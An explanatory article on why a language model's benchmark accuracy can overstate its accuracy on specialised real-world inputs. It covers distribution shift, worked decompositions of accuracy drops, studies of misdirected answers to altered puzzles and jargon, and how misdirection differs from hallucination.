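# Why a model's accuracy can fall between benchmark prompts and specialised real-world inputs

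## What a benchmark score says about inputs it did not contain

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a reply. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. For example, the benchmark GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, and a reply is right if its answer exactly matches the stored one. The share of right replies is the model's accuracy on that benchmark. Developers publish these figures when they release a model, and buyers use them to choose one.

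After release, the model receives inputs that were not in the benchmark. A hospital sends clinical notes full of abbreviations, an engineering firm sends part numbers, and members of the public send incomplete questions. Accuracy on this deployed traffic can be far below the published score. Often the reply shows no sign of a problem, because the model writes a fluent answer to a different question from the one the user asked.

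### Accuracy is an average over a distribution

A model does not have a single accuracy. For any particular input x there is some chance, c(x), that the model's answer is right. A distribution, P(x), states how often each input occurs in a given source. Accuracy on that source is the average of the first quantity, weighted by the second:

accuracy = sum over all x of P(x) × c(x)

The chances c(x) depend on the model, but the weights P(x) depend on who sends the inputs. The same model's accuracy can therefore differ from one customer to the next.

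A benchmark score is this average taken over the benchmark's own prompts, usually with equal weights. It would also be a fair estimate of accuracy on a customer's traffic if someone had drawn the prompts at random from that traffic, but this rarely happens. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items and 7.0% used nothing else. Even those samples came from a space of tasks that the benchmark's makers had defined, which need not match anybody's traffic. Far more benchmarks used items written by hand or taken from an older benchmark, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam taken without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses the questions can't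 predict performance on larger numbers.

Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, argue more generally that weighting prompts equally makes sense only if the prompts represent some target use, and the target differs from user to user. When they reweighted the prompts at random, a model's accuracy changed by up to 10% on three of the four benchmarks they studied. On one of these, a test of whether a statement follows from a passage, the top two models swapped places in about half of the weightings. Random reweighting is a mild test, because it almost never favours one kind of prompt heavily, whereas a specialist's use does.

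A margin of error doesn't show how a model will perform on inputs unlike the benchmark's questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats those questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and recommends that evaluators report a standard error for each score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the broader universe of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Ward notes in shorthand fall outside that universe of similar questions, so a narrow interval around a score of 90% doesn't limit how far below 90% the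 model may fall on them.

### From training data to traffic, and from test prompts to traffic

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of inputs a model was trained or tested on and the distribution it receives in use. People often confuse these two kinds of shift. A difference between the training data and the inputs in use affects how well the model performs, while a difference between the test prompts and the inputs in use affects how well the benchmark score predicts that performance.

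Whether a benchmark resembles real inputs is a separate question from whether the training data does. Suppose a developer trains a model on many contracts, tests it on school science and sells it to a law firm. The score is a poor guide for the firm, but the model may still be good at contracts. If the firm instead builds a benchmark from its own queries, about a legal system that barely features in the training data, the model will do badly and the score will correctly show it. The dangerous case is when the benchmark resembles the training data but the real inputs resemble neither. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles the text of its pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), and still fail when users' goals or unstated assumptions are different.

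Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, give a clear example of the gap between a model's training data and the prompts it receives in use. They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on real chatbot prompts from one group of users, such as people in Tokyo. Then they gave each model prompts from another group, such as Californians, and compared its replies with those of the same starting model fine-tuned on Californian prompts. Across 192 settings, which varied the period, the type of user or the place, the mismatched model lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons, as judged by another language model. This is not a 73-point fall in accuracy, and it does not involve a benchmark score.

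The two gaps also differ in who can measure them. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) points out that the training data of large models is often not public, so outsiders have to guess how new an input is to a model. Customers can more easily compare test prompts with their own traffic, since many benchmarks are public.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

When the inputs change, the right answer to a given input may change too. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the usual definitions of covariate shift and concept shift, where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y|x) is the relation between an input and its right answer. In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. In concept shift, p(y|x) changes.

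A hospital pharmacist might spend all day asking a model which drugs on a list, written in ward shorthand, interact with warfarin, a blood thinner. A general benchmark contains few such questions, but the right answer to each is the same in both settings, so this is a covariate shift. The shift can be severe. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists highly specialised jargon, along with a change of language, among the shifts that can abruptly degrade a language model's performance.

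An analyst might upload a table of logins and payments and ask for the number of active customers. One company counts anyone who has logged in within thirty days as active, while another counts anyone with a paid contract. The right answer can therefore differ between companies even when the prompt and table are identical, which is called concept shift. More general knowledge won't help the model here, because the definition is private to each company.

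Whether a shift is concept shift or covariate shift depends on what counts as the input. If the analyst pastes the company's definition into the prompt, the input x is new and its right answer no longer depends on who is asking, so concept shift has become covariate shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) suggests a similar approach for ordinary prediction models. Its example is a model that predicts employment from census data, with an accuracy of 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. If people with the same recorded traits have different chances of being employed in the two states, one option is to look for further traits that make the relation between traits and employment stable across both.

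However, showing that the right answer to x has changed requires the same x in both sources. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the standard notion of concept shift is ill-defined where the two sources do not cover the same inputs. Free text nearly always has this problem, since two people rarely write the same prompt. Cai and colleagues deal with it by comparing performance only over inputs common to both sources. Their method also works with groups of inputs instead of single ones, which is the practical choice for prompts.

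### Splitting a drop into mix and within-slice parts

A slice is a subset of inputs of one kind, scored separately. Put every input into exactly one slice. Let w be a slice's share of the traffic, which is the sum of P(x) over the inputs in it, and let a be the accuracy on that slice, which is the sum of P(x) × c(x) over the same inputs, divided by w. Each slice then contributes w × a to the average, and the formula for accuracy regroups into

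accuracy on traffic = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

or in words, the sum over slices of (share of traffic × accuracy on that slice). This is an identity and holds for any slices that cover the traffic without overlapping.

The mix of prompts can matter a lot. Suppose a benchmark consists mostly of general prompts, with a few specialist ones, while a customer's traffic is mostly specialist.

| | General inputs | Specialist inputs | Overall accuracy |
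|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 95% of inputs, 92% right | 5% of inputs, 60% right | 90.4% |
| Traffic, if each slice is as hard as in the benchmark | 30% of inputs, 92% right | 70% of inputs, 60% right | 69.6% |
| Traffic, if its specialist inputs are harder | 30% of inputs, 92% right | 70% of inputs, 45% right | 59.1% |

The benchmark score is 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 60 = 90.4. With the customer's shares in place of the benchmark's, the same model scores 0.30 × 92 + 0.70 × 60 = 69.6, even though its accuracy on each slice is unchanged. If the customer's specialist inputs are also harder for the model than the benchmark's, and it gets 45% of them right, the score is 0.30 × 92 + 0.70 × 45 = 59.1.

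The headline score barely depends on the specialist prompts this customer cares about. If the model got all of them wrong, its benchmark score would fall only from 90.4% to 87.4%, but its accuracy on the customer's traffic would fall to 27.6%. Choosing by benchmark score can also mean choosing the wrong model. A rival with 88% accuracy on general prompts and 80% on specialist ones scores lower on the benchmark, at 87.6%. But if each kind of prompt is as hard in the customer's traffic as in the benchmark, the rival gets 82.4% on that traffic and the first model gets 69.6%.

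The total loss in the example is 90.4 − 59.1 = 31.3 points. Of these, 20.8 come from the change in the mix of prompts (90.4 − 69.6), and 10.5 come from the drop in accuracy within the specialist slice (69.6 − 59.1). The split depends on the order of the steps. If specialist accuracy falls first, while specialist prompts are still 5% of the total, the drop within the slice accounts for only 0.75 points and the mix for 30.55. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, describe a compromise that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 for comparing rates, such as death rates, between two populations. Her method weights each part by the average of the two populations, and here it gives 25.7 points for the mix and 5.6 for the slice. None of these splits is uniquely correct. Cai and colleagues concede that part of their own division is somewhat arbitrary too.

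It still makes sense to change the mix first, because the customer could have predicted the 20.8-point loss from the benchmark's results by slice and a count of the traffic, without scoring any real inputs. Finding the other 10.5 points requires checking answers to real specialist inputs. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) also considers the inputs first, then the relation between inputs and outcomes, and then looks for the subgroups where performance fell most.

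The within-slice part can include covariate shift, so it is not a measure of concept shift. In the example, the specialist inputs were harder, which is covariate shift on a finer scale, and finer slices would have moved some of the 10.5 points into the mix part. If the drop had instead come from the customer's terms meaning something different from the benchmark's, the 10.5 points would have looked the same.

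### Other causes of a gap

A benchmark score can also differ from accuracy in use for several reasons other than a shift in the inputs, and their effects would mostly appear in the within-slice part of the arithmetic above.

Test questions may have been in the model's training data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that systems trained on a benchmark's contents or formats may score higher than they would on unseen data. In that case, the gap between benchmark and real-world accuracy arises because the benchmark score is too high.

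The deployed task may be harder than the benchmark task for people as well as models. If the benchmark tests whether a model can explain one clause and the customer wants a whole contract reviewed, a human lawyer would also make more mistakes on the customer's task.

The scoring may differ, which can change the results greatly. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, traces a 48-point gap between one model and its peers to software that took the first answer letter in the model's explanation as its choice. On safety benchmarks, *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that changing the scorer moved the estimated rate of unsafe replies more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), though the sample was small and the paper calls the comparison suggestive.

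The serving system, meaning the software between the user and the model, may lower accuracy by cutting off long inputs, losing an attachment or running an older version of the model. An easy check is to send some of the benchmark's own prompts through the deployed system. If the score drops there too, the customer's inputs can't be the cause.

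## How an unfamiliar input gets a fluent answer to a different question

A language model writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time, using patterns in its training text to estimate what is likely to follow everything written so far. This procedure doesn't require the model to settle what the user meant before it starts to answer. Its interpretation shows only in which continuations it rates as likely. If the input resembles something common in the training text, the likely continuations are the ones that suit the common thing. The result can be a misdirected answer, which is a fluent, consistent answer to a question or reading other than the one the input posed.

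### Frequency and cues

A reading is one thing that an input could mean. A simple model of how readings compete is

weight of a reading ∝ its frequency in training × its fit to the cues

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the cues are whatever in the input favours one reading over another. Dividing each weight by the total gives each reading's share.

Suppose a nurse asks a general chatbot, "Which dressings should the ward order?" The figures here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. In the training text, "dressings" means salad dressings 95 times in 100 and wound coverings the other 5. The word "ward" favours wound coverings 5 to 1. If the nurse also writes that dressings are sterile wound coverings, the two cues together favour that meaning 200 to 1.

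| | Salad dressings | Wound coverings |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in training | 95 | 5 |
| Fit to the cues, short message | 1 | 5 |
| Frequency × fit | 95 | 25 |
| Share | 79% | 21% |
| Fit to the cues, with the definition | 1 | 200 |
| Frequency × fit | 95 | 1,000 |
| Share | 9% | 91% |

The cue in the short message favours wound coverings, but too weakly to outweigh the difference in frequency, which would take a ratio of more than 19 to 1. If the model always follows the more probable reading, the nurse gets advice about vinaigrette every time. If it chooses between readings in proportion to their probabilities, about one reply in five concerns wound coverings.

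This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining prior odds with evidence. It is useful because it predicts that misdirected answers should occur where the intended reading is rare and the input gives it little support. Using it doesn't require assuming that a language model literally carries out the calculation, and we can't look up the two quantities for a given model and message.

Earlier research also linked errors to frequency. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) cites *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that language models default to the task patterns most frequent in their training text.

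### A specialist term in its everyday sense

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested a small general-purpose model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on sentences from anonymised health records. One sentence describes staff applying "skin staples, and dressings" at the end of an operation. They asked the model whether "dressings" was medical jargon there, meaning a term that a layperson would probably not understand. It answered no, and its scores for the two options work out to about 98% for that answer. Keng and Sun attribute the error to the word's culinary sense. The model also answered no for "compression", which in another record meant a treatment for swelling before surgery, but those scores work out to only 62% for no and 38% for yes, so a slightly stronger cue might have reversed the answer.

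These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which meaning of the word the model used, and many laypeople know what a wound dressing is.

The general model correctly answered 58.8% of 2,990 such questions, half about jargon and half about ordinary words. Guessing would give 50%. The model scored 76.1% on 1,495 questions that asked it to pick a term's definition from five options. The wrong options were all definitions of other medical terms, so that task could detect the model confusing two arteries but was unlikely to detect it confusing a medical meaning with a cookery one.

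Keng and Sun gave the same questions to UltraMedical, a version of the model with further training on medical text. It scored lower on both tasks, getting 53.1% at recognising jargon and 74.1% at choosing definitions, though the second difference is within the margin of error. On the jargon questions that only one of the two models got right, the models made opposite errors. The general model made 197 errors, and in 196 of them it took jargon for ordinary language. UltraMedical made 368, and in 367 of them it took ordinary language for jargon, labelling words such as "elevated" and "vaccination" as specialist terms. It was also overconfident. In terms of the formula, the extra training seems to have raised the frequency of specialist readings generally, including for words in a medical note that didn't need one. The study compared only one pair of small models, and it couldn't separate the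 effect of the medical text from the effect of the particular training procedure.

Some older models barely distinguished the senses of a word. A model represents each word in context as a list of numbers, or vector, and one would expect "party" to get different numbers in a contract and in an invitation. Sengupta, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA*, compared these vectors across sentences that used specialist terms in different senses. In Falcon, a model from 2023, the average similarity never fell below 0.97, whether or not the sense was the same, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Other models of the time separated the senses better.

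### A famous problem in place of the one on the page

In a classic puzzle, an ant on each corner of a triangle picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. The probability of a collision is 3/4. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, changed the puzzle so that "all the ants randomly pick the clockwise direction". Ants that all walk clockwise never meet head-on, so the answer is now 0. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4. They correctly solved the original puzzle, counting eight equally likely combinations of directions and subtracting the two in which all the ants go the same way. In one reply, the model said it was interpreting the new wording as "randomly pick a direction".

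Mukhopadhyay and colleagues made 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles in this way. Three people checked the answers of six commercial models. OpenAI's o3 got 59.7% right, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%, while the older GPT-4o got 29.5%. The paper describes the models' accuracy on the original puzzles as near-perfect and people as doing better on the altered ones, but it gives no figures for either. Some of the official answers are open to dispute. In one puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fire, a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that have not eaten for three days. The official answer, the fire, is debatable, but the models chose the lions on the ground that they would be dead or too weak to hurt anyone. That is plausible only in the familiar version, where the lions have gone years without food.

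In a tighter comparison, Fascendini and colleagues took 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models answered all 60 items, the originals and the altered versions, ten times each, and 100 people answered six items each.

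| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models gave an inventive solution where a literal one was enough.

To test whether memory caused the errors, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that models answer the familiar riddle instead of the one they were given, since greater general ability would have helped with both. But recall doesn't make the error inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, yet Gemini solved 91.1% of the altered versions and Claude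 solved 30.1%.

Researchers can also do the reverse, keeping the mathematics of a famous problem and changing its story. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) did this with classic probability paradoxes in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* Sixteen model configurations did almost perfectly on nearly all the familiar versions, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average on the versions with changed stories. The true effect of familiarity may be larger, because some of the stronger models identified the original problem despite the changes.

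One of their problems changes both the story and the answer of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a booby prize, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. In the variant, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, which the contestant wants and only the contestant can recognise. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens one of the other two, choosing at random if both hide sheep. The opened door reveals the ordinary sheep.

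In 300 such games, each of the three prizes would be behind the contestant's first door 100 times on average. In the 100 games where that door hides the valuable sheep, the host has to reveal the ordinary one. In the 100 where it hides the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time, or in 50 games. In the remaining 100, the ordinary sheep is behind the contestant's door, so the host can't reveal it. The contestant therefore sees the ordinary sheep in 150 games and already has the valuable one in 100 of them. Staying is better, but several models answered "switch".

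### A missing detail filled with the commonest value

Suppose a British firm asks, "The invoice is dated 03/04/2026 and payable within 30 days. When is it due?" A model might reply that payment is due on April 3. That would be right if the invoice were dated March 4, as an American would read it. But the British firm's invoice is dated 3 April, so payment is due on 3 May. The same mistake can happen with any unit, jurisdiction or accounting convention that the sender takes for granted.

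If nothing in the input bears on the missing detail, the cues drop out of the formula. Every value then fits equally well, so the model's choice depends only on frequency. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues saw models assume standard values for quantities that a problem hadn't stated, such as gravitational acceleration, and answer questions related to but different from the ones asked.

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, found models filling in missing details without mentioning it. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary, made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing words with similar ones, and asked models whether each definition was correct. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inoperative until a failure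 occurs "in a primary element". Without that phrase, the definition no longer specifies what has to fail. GPT-5.2 accepted the shortened definition but wrote in its explanation that the spare takes over when the primary element fails, so it had judged the definition with the missing phrase restored.

Deletions were harder for every model to catch than substitutions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 83.2% of the definitions with replaced words but only 48.4% of those with a missing phrase. Every model accepted the same 69 false definitions, 62 of which had a phrase missing. Ejaz and colleagues acknowledge that some of these omissions are so slight that a person might let them pass too.

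The study's main results measure how well models judge definitions of the terms. The models accepted between 16.3% and 74.6% of the correct definitions and rejected between 63.0% and 96.2% of the false ones. GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode off scored best on false definitions and worst on correct ones because it rejected nearly everything. That is mostly a bias towards finding fault, and it doesn't show how often a model misreads these terms in a working prompt. The study also used only one prompt, whose published template has a place for the definition but none for the term.

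Models also fill in people's unstated characteristics, as they do with units and dates. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), a set of 100 short questions, includes a category where models tend to assume a stereotype, such as that a surgeon is a man. Eight models averaged 51.7% in that category.

### One phrase that decides the whole answer

In another BrainBench question, someone whose boat needs repair asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. The answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock, but many models recommend walking. Walking is good advice in most questions about short journeys, and here the short distance determines the reply even though the purpose of the trip rules out walking.

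Models averaged 40.0% on questions of this type. GPT-4o got none right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 73%. Tang argues that the failing models have the relevant knowledge, since a model that can explain what a repair dock is for knows enough to answer. They don't use it because the phrase about distance triggers a ready-made answer first.

The category results are rough. Each category has five questions, and although the paper's text reports ten runs per question, its tables contain 300 answers per model, which works out to three runs per question. A model's score in a category therefore rests on 15 answers, and one more correct answer raises it by 6.7 points. The author judged the questions easy for people but did not measure a human score.

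### Why benchmark questions carry more cues than working inputs

A benchmark question needs one right answer that a scorer can check, so its writer adds cues to rule out other readings. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded a puzzle whenever a model gave an unintended but valid answer. They also rewrote 43 open-ended puzzles as questions with a restricted set of answers, tried them on the models, and revised them until any remaining ambiguity no longer came from the wording. As a result, the test was more explicit than most workplace messages, even though it was intended to mislead models.

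Multiple-choice questions give the model even more help, because the right reading is printed among the options. Avena and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they removed the options from their probability problems. They attribute the drop partly to harder calculations and partly to losing the correct option as a hint about which path to explore. In the medical study's definition task, the prompt likewise included the correct definition of every term.

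People writing at work usually have a colleague in mind. The nurse doesn't need to explain "dressings" to a colleague on the ward, who knows what the storeroom holds and that the word there refers to wounds, not salad. The model receives only the text, without the strong cues the ward provides. It may know a great deal about wound care and show it on a medical benchmark whose questions spell everything out. In the invented example above, the same model gives the intended reading a probability of 91% with the definition and 21% without it.

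So a benchmark on the right subject can still overstate accuracy on a customer's inputs. Within that specialist subject, the model would be less accurate on the customer's questions than on the benchmark's, even if the customer's were no harder for someone who understood them.

### Why fluent prose gives no warning

Once a reply has begun with vinaigrettes, the most likely next words are about oil, vinegar and shelf life. Each new sentence has to fit the ones before it, so the reply becomes more consistent with its first reading of the input. Its fluency depends on how well the model can write about that reading, and the wrong reading usually has more training text behind it, so misreading the input need not make the prose worse.

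Checking the steps of the argument doesn't help much either. In the replies about the ants, every calculation after the first assumption is correct, so a reader who checks the working without rereading the question will approve it.

Avena and colleagues found some indirect evidence that such working can be convincing, at least to other models. They added a wrong suggestion to each of their counterintuitive probability problems and measured the relative fall in accuracy. A bare wrong answer lowered accuracy by 11%, and a wrong answer with a faulty justification written by the researchers lowered it by 7%. A wrong solution that a model had written earlier lowered it by 34%. For each problem, the researchers took this solution from the best-performing model that had got the problem wrong, so these solutions were probably more persuasive than average.

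Agreement between models is weak evidence that they have understood a question correctly, since models trained on similar text are likely to favour the same reading. On three of the BrainBench questions, none of the eight models answered correctly in any run.

### Whether altered puzzles resemble real work

One objection to much of this evidence is that the puzzle writers looked for questions on which the common reading is wrong, whereas in ordinary work it is usually right. Fascendini and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that if nearly every riddle in the training text has a trick answer, looking for a trick is statistically reasonable. They reply that, either way, the models aren't checking whether a given question needs a trick answer.

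Assuming the common reading may well be the best policy on average across the training text. But a hospital or an engineering firm sends many inputs that look like common ones and differ in a detail that matters, and for those customers the policy does badly. The altered riddles show that this error exists and what triggers it, but not how often it happens at work, so the 50.7% score on them shouldn't be read as an estimate of accuracy in an office.

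People also fall for familiar patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 142 people and 46 models on short everyday scenarios. In one, Ali turns on the stove. If the soup is on the stove, it gets warmer, but if it is on the table, it gets colder, and both people and models often got the table version wrong. People averaged 71% on the whole test, while GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, scored 90%.

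That supports a second objection, that newer models and models with a reasoning mode resist these errors better, but the results by model only partly confirm it.

| Test | What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM RECALL | GPT-4o to o3, a reasoning model | 29.5% | 59.7% |
| PHANTOM RECALL | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning | 46.3% | 54.4% |
| BrainBench | GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 | 39.7% | 70.7% |
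| BrainBench | GPT-5.4, reasoning turned on | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| BrainBench | Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning turned on | 77.3% | 80.3% |
| Altered riddles | Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.3% | 91.1% |
| Altered riddles | GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 | 46.6% | 43.5% |

Newer models usually do better, sometimes much better, but GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-4.1 on altered riddles. PHANTOM RECALL compares different models, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from other improvements. BrainBench isolated that effect by testing the same model with reasoning on and off, and found a gain of about three points. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 gained 26.7 points on questions about what a speaker really wants and lost 26.7 on questions about everyday physics, although each change amounts to four answers.

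Reasoning helped more with the counterintuitive probability problems. Avena and colleagues found that most models did clearly better on these problems with reasoning turned on, and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking scored highest, at 84%. The average across all 16 configurations was 59%, compared with 96% on standard textbook exercises. But extra reasoning can also make models more likely to fill in missing details without noticing the gap. Ejaz and colleagues found 78 false definitions that both of their reasoning models accepted and at least one model without reasoning rejected. They suggest that the reasoning models missed the gaps because they had the background knowledge to fill them.

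A model's general strength is also a poor guide to how well it handles altered wording. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 on the original riddles, by 98.8% to 81.3%, but scored 30.1% on the altered ones, where Haiku scored 61.6%. Both models were given the altered riddles with reasoning off, and Opus's score might rise with it on.

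## How to tell a misdirected answer from a hallucination

A model's answer can be true but not address what the user asked, or it can address the question but contain false statements.

Suppose a cardiologist asks a general chatbot, "What does pregnancy do to a patient with severe MS?" In a heart clinic, MS can mean mitral stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, but in most other text it means multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system. The replies below are invented.

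| | About mitral stenosis, as the cardiologist meant | About multiple sclerosis |
|---|---|---|
| True | Right answer: "The heart has to pump more blood, and with a narrowed valve this can push fluid into the lungs." | Misdirected answer: "Relapses usually become less frequent in late pregnancy, then more frequent for a few months after the birth." |
| False | Hallucination: "Pregnancy hormones gradually widen the valve." | Both failures: "Pregnancy permanently cures the disease." |

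Everything in the misdirected answer is true, so a neurologist who checked it against the literature would find no mistake. But it is useless to the cardiologist, and dangerous if a junior colleague takes it as reassurance about the patient's heart.

Short replies are harder to classify. "MS rarely makes pregnancy dangerous" is true of multiple sclerosis but false of severe mitral stenosis, so its truth depends on which disease it is about. To judge such a reply, a reviewer can have the model spell out the abbreviation, check the claim under that meaning, and then check separately whether the cardiologist meant the same thing.

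### Whether misdirection counts as hallucination

Some researchers define hallucination widely enough to include misdirected answers. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides it into eleven types under two headings. Factuality hallucinations contradict established knowledge or can't be verified. Faithfulness hallucinations conflict with the instruction, the supplied text or the rest of the answer, including by addressing the wrong subject or misunderstanding the information provided. A survey by Cossio (2025), *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, also lists departures from the instruction as hallucinations.

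*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) uses the term "intent hallucination" for any reply that leaves out part of a request or responds to something that wasn't in it, even if all its facts are right. In the paper's example, a user asks for three Spanish explorers who sailed round the world, and GPT-4o names Magellan, who was Portuguese. The paper calls this reply factually accurate, although Magellan died in the Philippines partway through the voyage.

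Others restrict "hallucination" to falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and call them "confident, plausible falsehoods" in the version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They discuss a case much like the cardiologist's, in which a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about cellphones. They explain that this doesn't fit their definition of an error because nobody can judge it from the prompt and the reply alone.

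*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as a confident incorrect response, and determines what is incorrect by comparing the response with a stored answer. If the stored answer to the cardiologist's question were about fluid in the lungs, a true reply about multiple sclerosis would count as incorrect. The definition therefore includes misdirected answers when scorers apply it this way.

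The choice of definition also affects whether hallucination is inevitable. Cossio describes a proof that any computable language model must hallucinate on some inputs. In that proof, any output other than the one correct output is a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues don't count "I don't know" as an error, so they can describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

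Hallucination here means a confident statement that is false or unsupported. There is a good case for a wider definition that includes misdirected answers, since both errors serve the user badly and a score that ignored misdirection would make the model look better than it is. But separate rates are more useful for diagnosis because the remedies differ, such as supplying a missing fact for a hallucination and explaining a misread abbreviation for a misdirected answer.

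### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the distribution of its training text. They prove that its error rate must be at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would misjudge whether a statement is valid. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

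Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

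They suggest stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is then worth

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 95% likely to be right expects to gain half a point by answering, and one that is 80% likely to be right expects to lose a whole point.

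Ordinary scoring also gives no credit for asking what the user meant, so it rewards guessing at a meaning. But a model guesses at a birthday because it lacks the date, whereas it may answer about the wrong disease despite containing detailed information about mitral stenosis, because it gave that reading of the prompt too little weight. Kalai and colleagues list prompts that differ substantially from the training text as a separate source of error.

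*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in a version without its main subject. For instance, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and attempted the rest. They mentioned what they had assumed, or that something was missing, in only 5.7% of those attempts.

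Among attempted answers, 39.1% were wrong on complete questions and 52.0% on incomplete ones. This difference was hard to detect from the wording of the replies. Wrong answers contained a hedge such as "I think" 27.3% of the time on incomplete questions and 22.3% on complete ones, a gap that could be due to chance.

The two raters who scored the replies marked many requests for clarification as wrong, contrary to the scoring rules. Sadi and colleagues had to relabel 247 replies that only asked for clarification or declined to answer.

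### Sorting errors by rewording the question

Kim and colleagues propose a re-elicitation test to determine whether a model lacks a fact or merely fails to produce it. The tester asks the same question in different words, without adding information, and checks whether any wording produces the right answer.

Kim and colleagues begin their case for a stricter vocabulary with an audit of 91 papers on text models from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title. Of these papers, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as output unfaithful to a source, and 4% as output that contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues followed some of the papers through every stage of the audit. Within that group, the papers that concluded models needed outside knowledge made up 15% of the original 91, and most of those (11%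 of the 91) had not checked whether a different wording would have removed the error.

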